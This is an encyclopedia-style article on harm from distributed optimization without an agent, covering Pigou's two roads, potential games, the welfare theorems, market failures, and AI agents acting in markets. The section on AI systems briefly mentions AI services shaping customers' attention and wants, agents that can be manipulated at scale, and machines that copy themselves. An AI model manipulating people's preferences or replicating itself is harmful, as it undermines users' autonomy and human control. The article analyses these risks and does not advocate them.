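# Misalignment without an agent in markets and other distributed optimization processes

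## How a process without an agent can pursue an objective

Misalignment without an agent is harm that arises when many parties pursue their own ends and their combined choices move a system, steadily and predictably, towards a state that the people affected do not want. Economists have studied such outcomes for more than a century, mostly as market failure. Since about 2014, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have also asked whether an economy run largely by AI systems could go wrong even if each system did what its owner asked. Much of their field instead concerns a single AI system with the wrong goals.

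Three cases recur in this literature. In a market, firms and buyers respond to prices, and their responses determine what gets made and who gets it. On a platform with a recommender system, software picks what each user sees next, and a great many creators learn what the software promotes and produce more of it. In an economy of AI agents, programs do the buying and selling. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) notes that such programs already bid for display advertisements and set prices on platforms such as Amazon. Someone may design part of the system, as when a company writes the recommender's code, but nobody directs the whole.

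An *optimization process* reliably moves a system towards states that score higher on some measure, whether or not anyone chose that measure. Lowering a quantity also counts, because it raises the quantity's negative. A *distributed process* is one in which many parties take the steps and none of them directs the whole. An *agent* is a single party that has goals and chooses actions to reach them. An AI agent is an AI system that does this for a user or firm. The *proxy objective* of a process is the measure it actually pushes up, as opposed to what the people affected want. The *misalignment of a process* is a persistent gap between what it brings about and what those people want.

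### Optimization without an optimizer

*The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system without referring to an agent. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states into a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, instead defined optimization by how improbable an outcome would be without an agent that ranks it highly. A ball in a valley fits the essay's definition because it still ends up at the bottom after a nudge. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't fit it, because shifting one of them by a few inches probably changes where they all come to rest.

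The essay also discusses how far a system can be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot moving a vase can be divided neatly, but a tree growing upwards cannot. The tree is also much harder to redirect. Changing a few entries in the robot's memory will send the vase somewhere else, whereas giving the tree leaves of a different shape would mean altering the genes in all its cells at once. A market looks more like the tree in both respects, which would make a misaligned market hard to correct.

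The research agenda *Defining optimization* acknowledges that optimization still has no accepted formal definition and that people tend to feel they know it when they see it. A companion page, *Order-theoretic optimization*, warns that being able to rank a system's states does not mean anyone inside the system holds that ranking. A definition this loose also covers bacteria and rolling stones, so calling a process optimization tells us little about how dangerous it is.

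### Pigou's two roads

In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou described two roads leading to the same place. Drivers left to choose for themselves would spread out until driving a cart was equally troublesome on both. Yet moving a few carts off the crowded road might greatly help those still on it and barely slow anyone on the other. McDonald (2013) recounts in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* that Pigou meant the example to show that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much. The economist Frank Knight replied in 1924 that a private owner of the crowded road would charge an efficient price for it. Pigou dropped the example from later editions, but transport economists revived it in the 1950s and applied it to roads that nobody charges for, which it had suited all along.

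*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) gives the simplest numerical example, which has two roads. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it takes 15 minutes with a quarter of them and an hour with all of them. There are so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects the travel time.

Suppose everyone starts on the wide road. The narrow one is empty, so some drivers switch to it. As long as anyone remains on the wide road, x is below 1 and the narrow road is faster, so drivers keep switching until everyone is on the narrow road. Everyone then spends 1 hour, and nobody gains by going back. This is an *equilibrium*, game theorists' term for a state in which no participant gains by changing only their own behaviour.

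The drivers could do better than the equilibrium. If a share x of them spends x hours and the remaining 1 − x spend 1 hour, the average journey takes x² + (1 − x) hours. This average is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. With that even split, nobody would be worse off than at the equilibrium, because half the drivers would still take an hour and the other half would take thirty minutes.

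The drivers are minimizing x²/2 + (1 − x), where x is the share of drivers on the narrow road, rather than the average journey. When a small group switches to the narrow road, each member saves 1 − x hours, and the quantity falls by that saving multiplied by the size of the group. Every switch that a driver has reason to make therefore lowers the quantity, and it stops falling only when everyone is on the narrow road.

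| Share on narrow road | Time on narrow road | Hidden function, x²/2 + (1 − x) | Average journey in hours, x² + (1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 min | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 15 min | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 1/2 | 30 min | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 3/4 | 45 min | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 60 min | 0.50 | 1.00 |

No driver chose the hidden function or needs to have heard of it. Nobody would want to reduce it for its own sake, because it is lowest, at 0.50, when every driver spends a full hour on the road. Still, the drivers find its minimum as reliably as the ball finds the bottom of the valley. If the police sent a tenth of them back to the wide road one morning, they would gradually return to the other road after the police left. The hidden function is the proxy objective, while the drivers want a short average journey. The misalignment is the 15-minute difference between the 45-minute average they could have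 and the 60 minutes they actually spend.

The gap arises because each driver considers only their own travel time. One more driver on the narrow road spends x hours there and also slows down everybody already on it, adding another x hours in total. Economists call the delay to the others an externality, and a toll equal to it would close the gap.

*Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, 1955) gives the general form of the hidden function for whole networks. It is the sum, over all roads, of the travel times that successive drivers would meet as traffic on each road built up from zero to its actual level. A related paper, *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network* (Beckmann and McGuire, 1955), sets out the two levels of analysis behind this. Each driver takes traffic conditions as given, although all the drivers' choices together create those conditions.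 According to *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004), none of the book's reviewers saw the importance of the result. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten did see how easily one could read too much into it. They remarked that equilibria in mechanics also minimize or maximize something, which had led to "some speculation about nature's grand design."

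### How wide the gap can grow

At equilibrium, Pigou's drivers spend 4/3 of the total time they need to. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that this ratio is never higher in a network where the delay on every road is a linear function of its traffic, meaning a fixed time plus an amount proportional to the traffic. The proof starts by halving the equilibrium traffic on every road. With linear delays, this is the best way to route half the drivers, and their total travel time is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. Adding the other half back, by any routes, increases the total travel time by at least half of the equilibrium total. The best routing of all the drivers therefore takes at least three quarters of the equilibrium total.

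If travel times need not be linear in traffic, the average travel time at equilibrium can be any multiple of the optimum. Suppose the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full and then jams. Everybody still ends up on it and spends an hour, while the best split would bring the average down to about 17 minutes. With higher powers, the best average approaches zero. Roughgarden and Tardos also give a more general bound. If the total travel time on each road is never more than some fixed multiple of that road's term in the hidden function, then total travel time at equilibrium is at most that multiple of the optimum. The hidden function is a proxy for total travel time, so the bound limits the damage the proxy can do when it stays close to the aim.

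Improving one part of a system can make the whole worse. In an example due to Dietrich Braess, drivers choose between two routes, each made up of one road that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of all drivers using it. The drivers split evenly, and everyone needs an hour and a half. Then a free, instantaneous link is built that lets drivers chain the two x-hour roads together. Every driver takes it, so each of those roads now takes a full hour and everyone needs two hours.

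The gap can also vanish. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) traces it in Pigou's network as traffic grows. With half the full number of drivers or fewer, there is no gap, because sending everyone down the narrow road is the best plan. The ratio peaks at 4/3 with the full number and fades beyond it, once most of the extra drivers have to use the wide road. For real traffic in Singapore, *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an upper estimate between 1.11 and 1.22. This inefficiency is real but well below the textbook case, which is a reason to measure a process's misalignment before calling it severe.

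The table above also illustrates Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. Under this law, a measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once they optimize hard for the measure. Until half the drivers have switched, the hidden function and the average journey time fall together, and an observer might take one for a decent proxy for the other. After that, each further fall in the hidden function makes the average journey longer. The law usually concerns a target that somebody set, such as exam results or sales figures, but nobody set one on Pigou's roads. Recommender systems lie in between, since a company may choose to reward clicks or viewing time, and creators it has never met then do much of the work of increasing them.

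### Structural risk

The harm on Pigou's roads involves no reckless driver and no collapsed road, so it fits badly into the usual division of AI risks into misuse, where people apply a technology unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how a technology shapes the incentives of everyone around it and is shaped by them in turn. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse or accidents looks for one party whose better behaviour would have made the harm much less likely, but a structural risk stays about the same whichever single party changes. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First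 World War. The trains ran just as their builders intended, but on one interpretation, which historians still debate, the interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization and so helped bring on the war.

The drivers meet this criterion. If one public-spirited person returns to the wide road, everyone else's journey stays as long as before. If half the drivers returned, the average journey would drop to 45 minutes, but each of them would spend an hour on a trip that took the others 30 minutes, and each could save time by switching back.

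Real cases rarely fit a single category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its sensors detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to work, but engineers had turned that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. This accident had structural causes, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accordingly treats the categories as overlapping. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested reading "structural" to mean that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. The Uber case shows that this is a different criterion, because one can blame the engineers and still suspect that others under the same pressure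 would have done the same.

### When talk of an objective is exact

Pigou's drivers provably minimize x²/2 + (1 − x), but claims that a market maximizes growth, or that a platform and its creators maximize attention, may just summarize what an observer has seen so far.

In game theory, a process without an agent has an objective in an exact sense when participants' self-interested moves provably raise a single function. In a *potential game*, whenever one participant changes strategy, that participant's gain equals the change in the function. If each participant has finitely many options, any sequence of self-interested improvements then ends in an equilibrium. The function can also rise without matching each participant's gain. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) studies agents that each choose a priority level, with higher levels served first. An agent's gain need not equal the rise in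 any common function, but every move that helps an agent raises its own level, so the sum of all the levels rises with each such move until no agent can gain. With N agents and K levels, this takes at most N(K − 1) moves.

Often no such function exists. The result of Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten requires that the delay on a road depend only on that road's traffic. Boyce and colleagues report that later work relaxed this requirement, but only where the influence between any two roads is the same in both directions. The same condition applies to different kinds of vehicle. If lorries slow cars more than cars slow lorries, the equilibrium generally no longer solves any such minimization problem. In other settings the participants may never settle. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player's improvement undoes the other's,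 so they can keep switching for ever. Candogan, Parrilo and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, showed how to split the incentives in any finite game into a potential part, which works like a common interest, and a "harmonic" part, which reflects this kind of circular conflict.

Bichler and colleagues turned that split into a score from 0 to 1, which they call potentialness, and tested whether it predicts how learning programs behave. In randomly generated games, the programs rarely settled when the score was below 0.4 and mostly did when it was above 0.6. The average score fell as the number of players or options grew, which is a reason not to assume that a large economy must have a hidden objective. But trading rules add structure that random games lack. Ordinary first-price and second-price auctions scored much higher than all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay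 their bids. When each bidder knew the others' valuations, the programs settled in the first-price and second-price auctions but not in the all-pay auctions. So whether an economy of AI agents has anything like an objective may depend on the rules under which the agents trade. A high score means only that the programs are likely to settle, whether or not people will like the outcome.

Where no one has found such a function, saying that a process has an objective remains a description, but observers can check it. The criterion in *The ground of optimization* suggests disturbing the system in various ways and seeing whether it returns to the same kind of state. Passing this test would justify using the description for prediction. It would not establish that some fixed quantity rises at every step, or settle whether the process should be called an agent. A recommender system can involve both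 a known function and a description of this kind. If its code ranks videos by predicted viewing time, that is exactly what the ranking maximizes. The further claim that the software and its creators together maximize viewing time needs its own proof or evidence.

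## Welfare economics: markets serve people unless they fail in known ways

Pigou's drivers waste time because nobody charges them for the delay they cause. Welfare economics, the study of how well an economy serves its members, rests on a theorem about an economy in which everything has a price. In such an economy, people who pursue only their own interests still reach an outcome that can't be improved for one person without harming another. Many economists therefore see a market as a process that serves people unless it fails in one of several known ways, each with a standard remedy.

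### The First Welfare Theorem

An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The equilibrium on Pigou's roads is not Pareto efficient, since an even split would help half the drivers and harm nobody. According to the First Welfare Theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, every consumer buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, every firm makes as much profit as it can, and supply matches demand. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto stated a version of the theorem in 1906, and Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave it its modern form in the early 1950s.

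The theorem has four main conditions. Buyers and sellers take prices as given, because none of them is large enough to move a price. Markets are complete, meaning that everything that affects anyone's welfare, including harm to bystanders, has a price. People know what they are buying. The last condition, local nonsatiation, is that for each person, close to any bundle of goods there is another they would like slightly better.

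The proof needs only addition. Suppose that another way of running the economy would leave Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Ann's new bundle must cost more than she had to spend, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. If Ben's cost less, he could have bought it with a little extra and been better off than with his old bundle, which was supposed to be the best he could afford. Together, the new bundles therefore cost more than the old ones. But the firms were already making the most valuable output they could at these prices, so the economy cannot produce the new bundles, and the alternative is impossible.

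The argument works even if people have no goodwill and nobody understands the economy as a whole, but it requires every condition to hold. For example, if Ann's welfare depends on a factory's smoke as well as on what she buys, cleaner air could make her better off even if her new bundle costs no more than her old one, and the first step of the argument fails.

The First Welfare Theorem applies only at equilibrium, and it doesn't establish that an equilibrium exists or that trade will lead to one. On Pigou's roads, each selfish change of route provably brings the drivers closer to equilibrium, but the theorem includes no similar result for trade.

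### Knowledge that no planner has

The theorem also takes as given what everybody wants and what firms can make. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that this skips the real problem, because nobody ever has all that information. Much of it concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, so a central planner who relies on them cannot use this knowledge.

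In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a tin mine closes, and the price of tin rises. Tin users elsewhere use less and turn to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Hardly any of them know what happened, and it makes no difference to them whether demand rose or supply fell. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction without anyone ordering them to.

This defence of markets is sturdier than the theorem in that it does not require prices to adjust perfectly. Hayek conceded that the adjustments are probably never "perfect" in the economist's sense, but he thought perfection was a misleading standard and that markets should be compared with a planner. But people who watch only the price learn only what has affected it. If smelting tin poisons a river and nobody charges the smelter, the users of tin will not learn of the damage from the price.

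### One dollar, one vote

Hayek treated the place where tin is "more profitably employed" as the place of "more urgent need". The two coincide when buyers have similar amounts to spend. But if their budgets differ, a rich buyer acting on a whim can outbid a poor buyer who needs the good. The outcome may still be Pareto efficient, because any correction would make the rich buyer worse off.

Negishi (1960) proved in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from a little more money, so someone who would gain little utility from another dollar has a large weight.

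Suppose ten loaves are for sale to two buyers, one with 9 coins and the other with 1, who have nothing else to spend their money on. The price settles at one coin a loaf, so the richer buyer gets 9 loaves and the poorer buyer gets 1. Let each person's utility be the natural logarithm of the number of loaves they have. The marginal utility of bread is then 1/c for someone with c loaves, so bread matters less to people the more of it they have. Since a loaf costs one coin, the marginal utility of money is 1/9 for the richer buyer and 1 for the poorer. The inverses of these values, 9 and 1, equal the buyers' wealth in coins.

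If a and b are the numbers of loaves going to the richer and the poorer buyer, the market maximizes 9 ln a + ln b, subject to a + b = 10. Moving bread from the richer buyer to the poorer lowers the first term at a rate of 9/a and raises the second at a rate of 1/b. These rates are equal when a = 9 and b = 1. With equal weights, each buyer would get five loaves.

| Loaves for richer and poorer buyer | Sum with weights 9 and 1 | Sum with equal weights |
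|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 16.09 | 3.22 |
| 7 and 3 | 18.61 | 3.04 |
| 9 and 1 | 19.78 | 2.20 |
| 9.5 and 0.5 | 19.57 | 1.56 |

The result also extends from a single good to many. When buyers with fixed budgets compete for a fixed stock of goods, and their tastes belong to a fairly broad family, the equilibrium maximizes the sum of each buyer's budget times the logarithm of their utility. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022) stresses that this sum is not part of the definition of equilibrium, which only requires prices to bring demand into line with supply. The market therefore has an objective in exactly the same sense as Pigou's drivers, and again nobody chose it. *Matching Markets* (2021) describes how splitting one buyer into several with the same tastes, who share the original budget, leaves their combined purchases unchanged, so one person with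 9 coins has the same weight in the market as nine such people with 1 coin each.

The weights depend on how one measures utility, and many economists deny that one person's utility can be compared with another's. In *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) answer with Francis Edgeworth's nineteenth-century proposal to count the smallest improvement a person can notice as one unit for everybody. Psychologists have found that the smallest noticeable change is roughly proportional to the starting level, which leads to logarithmic utility. If people are also equally sensitive to some basic good, such as money saved for their children, each person's weight equals their wealth in that good. Argenziano and Gilboa call this "one dollar one vote" and contrast it with the "one person one vote" of Edgeworth's equal units. They attribute the inequality to the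 unequal wealth people bring to the market, which the market takes as given, rather than to trade.

The standard response is the Second Welfare Theorem. Under somewhat stronger conditions, a society can reach any Pareto efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. In practice, governments lack the detailed information this requires, and taxes on earnings change how much people work. The weights also change with income, so people whose earnings shrink count for less in what the market maximizes, even if it stays efficient.

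### Externalities and the half-hour toll

The list of market failures starts with externalities such as the delay on the narrow road. Pigou, whom McDonald quotes, also counted benefits that third parties can't be charged for. The remedy named after him is therefore a tax equal to the harm or a subsidy equal to the benefit.

At the even split, each driver on the narrow road adds a total of half an hour to the others' journeys. Suppose the toll on that road is worth half an hour of a driver's time, and all drivers value time equally. Journey time plus toll on the narrow road is then equivalent to x + 1/2 hours, compared with 1 hour on the wide road. Drivers join the narrow road while x is below 1/2 and leave it while x is above 1/2, so they settle at the even split, where the average journey takes 45 minutes.

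Yet the toll alone leaves no driver better off. Those on the narrow road drive for 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30, while the rest still drive for an hour. The toll revenue equals the entire gain, an average of 15 minutes per driver, since half the drivers pay 30 minutes' worth each. If the road authority returns this money in equal shares, every driver gains the equivalent of 15 minutes, but if it wastes the money, the toll achieves nothing. The same problem arises beyond Pigou's example. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini, 2017) cites a proof that in any network with linear delays, tolls of this kind bring no improvement if the payments are counted as a loss.

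Setting the toll also takes information. On Pigou's roads, a toll of half an hour is right however many people are driving, but on Braess's network the right toll depends on traffic. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that if the authority sets tolls for full traffic and only half the drivers turn up, the tolls keep them off the free link, which is the best route at that level of traffic, and each journey takes 75 minutes instead of 60. Setting tolls is also harder when drivers value time differently. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) notes that on some networks, the standard toll then produces more congestion than no toll. Tolls that work for such a mixed population can still exist, but finding them takes more than measuring the traffic on each road separately.

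Two famous objections accept that externalities cause harm but deny that a government needs to tax them. The first is Knight's point about a private owner, made in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost* (1924), which holds for the two roads. An owner who charges a toll worth t hours attracts a share 1 − t of the drivers and collects t(1 − t), which is largest at t = 1/2, Pigou's toll. But this result requires that only one road be congested. In *The Knight–Pigou Debate Revisited*, Salant and Seegert (2018) found that when two or more congested roads each have a private toll-setter, the owners choose Pigou's tolls only in a special case.

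The second objection comes from Coase (1960). *The Problem of Social Cost* discusses the usual example of a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Suppose the smoke costs a laundry next door $100 a day and the factory can fit a filter for $60 a day. The factory will buy the filter if the law gives the laundry a right to clean air, and the laundry will gain by paying for it if the law allows the smoke. As long as the two can bargain cheaply, the filter gets fitted either way and the law affects only who pays. Now suppose the laundry could instead move to an equally good site for $30 a day. A tax of $100 a day on the smoke would still make the factory spend $60 a day on a filter, although moving the laundry would cost half as much. Coase argued that the harm depends on both parties, so it is a mistake to assume that the polluter should always be the one to change.

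Bargaining works well for a factory and a laundry but badly for Pigou's drivers, because thousands of strangers would have to agree on who stays off the narrow road, and each would prefer it to be someone else. Coase knew that bargaining can cost more than it saves. Most of the harms discussed in connection with AI involve large numbers of people, so they resemble the drivers' problem more than the laundry's.

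### Hidden quality, market power and missing markets

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to show how hidden information can destroy trade. Suppose that owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, spread evenly, and that buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. Every car ought to change hands, but only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. These cars are worth $500 to their owners on average and $750 to buyers, so no buyer will pay $1,000. At $600, the cars on offer are worth only $450 to buyers. The same thing happens at every price, so no car sells. Warranties help because they are cheap to offer on a good car and expensive on a bad one. Independent inspections and laws that force sellers to disclose faults also help.

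Market power breaks the condition that everybody takes prices as given. Imagine ten customers who would pay $10, $9, $8 and so on down to $1 for a product that costs $3 to make. Competition pushes the price down to $3. A single seller makes the most profit, $16, by charging $7 and selling four units. The customers who would have paid $6, $5 and $4 go without, although each values the product at more than it costs to make. The seller could profit from selling to them too, but would have to cut the price for everyone else. Economists call a price above the competitive level *supracompetitive*. Governments respond by blocking mergers, prosecuting price-fixing and, where a single supplier is unavoidable, regulating its price.

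Missing markets are the most damaging item on the list. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1986 that when some markets are missing or some people lack information, a competitive equilibrium is almost never efficient, even compared with what a government with no better information could achieve. Car insurers, for example, cannot watch each customer, so they base premiums on average accident rates. A driver who has another drink makes accidents more likely and raises everyone's premium very slightly, but pays almost none of the total increase. The driver can't sell a promise to stay sober, because no one could check it. A tax on alcohol may reduce accidents and premiums by enough to leave everybody better off.

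Some information is always hidden and some markets are always missing, so this result undercuts the idea that market failures are exceptions to a rule of efficiency. It does not show that the failures are large or that governments will correct them. Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that a helpful policy exists, but someone still has to find it and have a reason to adopt it. Economists who trust markets can accept the theorem and base their argument on Hayek's comparison instead.

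### Manipulation for profit

In all these cases people know what they want, and something stops them getting it. Akerlof and the economist Robert Shiller argued in their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools* that competition also produces manipulation wherever it is profitable. Supermarket queues stay about equally long because shoppers join the shortest one. Akerlof and Shiller applied the same reasoning to human weaknesses. If a shop can get people to pay too much by playing on their cravings or confusion, some firm will eventually do so, and any firm that declines leaves the profit to a rival.

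The First Welfare Theorem measures outcomes against the preferences people reveal in their choices, which is a problem when advertising shapes those preferences. If an advertisement creates a craving, buying the product satisfies it, so the outcome can be Pareto efficient even if the buyer is worse off by their own later judgement. Competition can also supply protection, such as honest reviews and brands with reputations to lose. But people who have been fooled don't know they need protection, so demand for it tends to be weakest where the harm is greatest. Consumer law is the usual remedy, and it requires lawmakers to decide which choices not to accept as evidence of what benefits the buyer.

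### When AI systems do the choosing

AI agents could bring real markets closer to the theorem's conditions. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect agents that compare prices and research products for their users to cut the cost of trading substantially. But nobody can specify a person's preferences completely, so an AI that buys on someone's behalf, a *proxy consumer*, will sometimes buy the wrong things. Even if prices stay the same, its user ends up with a worse bundle, as if they had made the mistake themselves. Many such mistakes can also shift prices so that they no longer reflect what people want, which misleads even those who shop for themselves.

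Hadfield and Koh give two conditions under which prices still work when AI systems make mistakes. Each consumer must be too small to affect prices noticeably, and the mistakes must average out to zero and be independent of one another. Suppose 10,000 shopping agents each order one loaf too many or one too few, at random. Their combined order will typically be off by about 100 loaves, which bakers will hardly notice. But if all the agents run on one model that is slightly biased toward bread, and each orders one loaf too many, the order will be off by 10,000. Copies of one model share their mistakes, and a third party who learns to manipulate one copy can manipulate them all. So in an economy where a few companies supply most of the agents, independence looks less likely to hold than the first condition. Hadfield and Koh compare the possible effect on the wider economy to the "flash crash"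 of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

Not every distortion harms consumers. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which imperfect AI shoppers change the shape of demand in a way that lowers prices, and consumers can gain more from this than they lose through the shoppers' mistakes. In a model of matching by Liang (2025), however, errors can leave people worse off. Each person has an AI "clone" that searches for a partner among an unlimited number of other people's clones. When people differ in enough respects, even small errors in the clones make this search worse than meeting just two candidates face to face. Both models are theoretical, and which effect dominates in a real market will depend on what the agents are buying and what mistakes they make.

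Bargaining creates a different problem, because people can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than they are. They can rarely choose a human negotiator's preferences, but they may be able to set an AI agent's freely. If both sides choose stubborn agents, deals that would have benefited both can fall through. Hadfield and Koh see a danger of a race to the bottom, even though each agent would be doing exactly what its owner intended. They suggest extensions of familiar remedies: a register that ties each AI agent to a legally responsible person or firm, and licences for agents that work in fields such as law or finance. They also mention a model in which prices fail to restrain machines that copy themselves.

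Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, rewrites the First Welfare Theorem for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The usual theorem assumes that the people who choose are the people whose welfare counts, and that everything else is a tool. Perrier allows an AI system to be a tool, a delegate that chooses for someone, an agent whose own welfare counts because it directs itself, or a being whose welfare counts on other grounds, such as consciousness. Perrier also treats rights that affect people's autonomy as goods, and shows that the usual proof by adding up costs still works under seven conditions. Several of these adapt the original theorem's conditions. The new ones include requirements that AI delegates in effect choose as the people they serve would want, that nobody manipulate another's beliefs or preferences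 without paying for it or answering to some rule, and that buyers be able to verify what they are getting.

The condition on delegates nearly assumes the conclusion, since markets with AI delegates should work like markets without them if the delegates already choose what their users would want. Perrier presents the theorem partly as a way to find out which assumption has failed. In one of the paper's examples, AI systems produce certificates of authenticity so convincing that genuine and fake goods sell at the same price, which recreates Akerlof's problem with used cars. In another, an AI company sells a cheap and useful service while also shaping its customers' attention and wants. The market for the service clears, but customers can still lose overall. Perrier grants that these are ordinary market failures but argues that AI changes how common they are and their scale. When a condition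 fails, the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient outcome, though the outcome may still be efficient.

One result bounds the harm a delegate can do. Suppose an AI's score for any bundle is always within 5 points of its user's actual welfare. At worst, the AI overrates the bundle it picks by 5 points and underrates the best one by 5, so the user loses at most 10. This resembles the bound that Roughgarden and Tardos proved for roads, but it covers only a single user facing fixed prices. It doesn't cover the case that Hadfield and Koh worry about, in which millions of delegates move the prices together.

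Perrier's version of efficiency also holds laws and other institutions fixed. An economy can meet all seven conditions and still leave everyone worse off than they would be under different rules.

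## Competitive pressure as a process no one steers

Welfare economists treat each market failure as a separate problem with its own remedy. Several writers on AI instead see most market failures as instances of one pattern, in which competition pushes all participants towards the same result and whoever refuses loses ground to someone who doesn't. On this view, who the participants are and what they want matter little.

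### A value traded for an advantage

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes the pattern. People competing for one thing get a chance to pull ahead by giving up something else they value. Those who take it prosper, so the others must do the same or drop out. Once everyone still competing has done so, nobody has an advantage, and they have all lost what they gave up.

One of Alexander's examples is the competition for houses near good schools. Suppose a hundred families bid for a hundred houses, and the highest bidders get the best ones. A couple can outbid others for a better house if both parents take paid jobs. Once every couple has done so, prices are higher and each family lives in the house it would have had anyway, with less time at home. All of them might prefer to go back to one income, but a couple that did so alone would lose its house. An economist would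 add that the second jobs produce something and that the higher prices enrich the sellers, so society loses less than the buyers do.

In the harshest cases, those who keep the value disappear. Alexander imagined rats on a crowded island, where groups that give up art to spend more time looking for food gradually replace the rest. Where competition is milder, people survive but remain stuck with practices they would rather change. Scientists might all prefer stricter statistics, for example, yet anyone who adopted them alone would publish fewer striking results.

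Alexander listed four things that hold the pattern back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and workers, and coordination through laws or customs. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take, so competition benefits both groups. That can change if someone discovers a pesticide that raises the harvest but makes the drinkers ill without their knowing why, or invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply than people can. The pesticide is a case of hidden quality, like Akerlof's used cars, but the robot involves no market failure. The pickers lose their wages and therefore their weight in what the market maximizes, yet the outcome may remain Pareto efficient. Alexander expected technology to weaken all four restraints, and he saw a superintelligent AI with human values, placed above all competition,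 as the only lasting solution.

The reply *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that this is too pessimistic because it seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, and suggests 95% instead. On Pigou's roads, if 5% of the drivers take the wide road out of kindness, the average journey drops from 60 minutes to about 57, about a fifth of the way to the best possible average of 45. Those drivers can keep being kind even if they get home late, but a kind firm with higher costs may go bankrupt. A little kindness therefore does the most good where it doesn't put competitors out of business.

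### An economy with no people in it

Alexander later applied the pattern to whole companies. *Ascended Economy?* (2016) begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a parent buys one of the cars to take a child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. Each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep digging mines and building railways that benefit nobody.

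Alexander raised an objection himself. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every supply chain should end with a human customer and every chain of ownership with a human shareholder. He thought this could fail only by accident. A steel company that buys mining robots and a robot company that buys steel might keep each other in business without other customers. Small errors might also add up. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest consumer, and each layer's aims differ slightly from the next layer's, the mine's output could end up far from what any consumer wants.

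The worry about layers is weaker than it sounds, because a mine only has to find a buyer who will pay for its ore, not work out what distant consumers want. As with Hayek's tin, the price carries the information, and a company that misjudges its own customers loses money before the error spreads far. Alexander also didn't expect this future, because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

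### Getting better at what can be measured

The scientists and house-buyers know what they are giving up, but the first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how a society could lose what it values without being able to tell. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compares trying to win the vote of a man called Bob with trying to help him decide how to vote. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't use this method, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to produce a feeling of certainty than knowledge.

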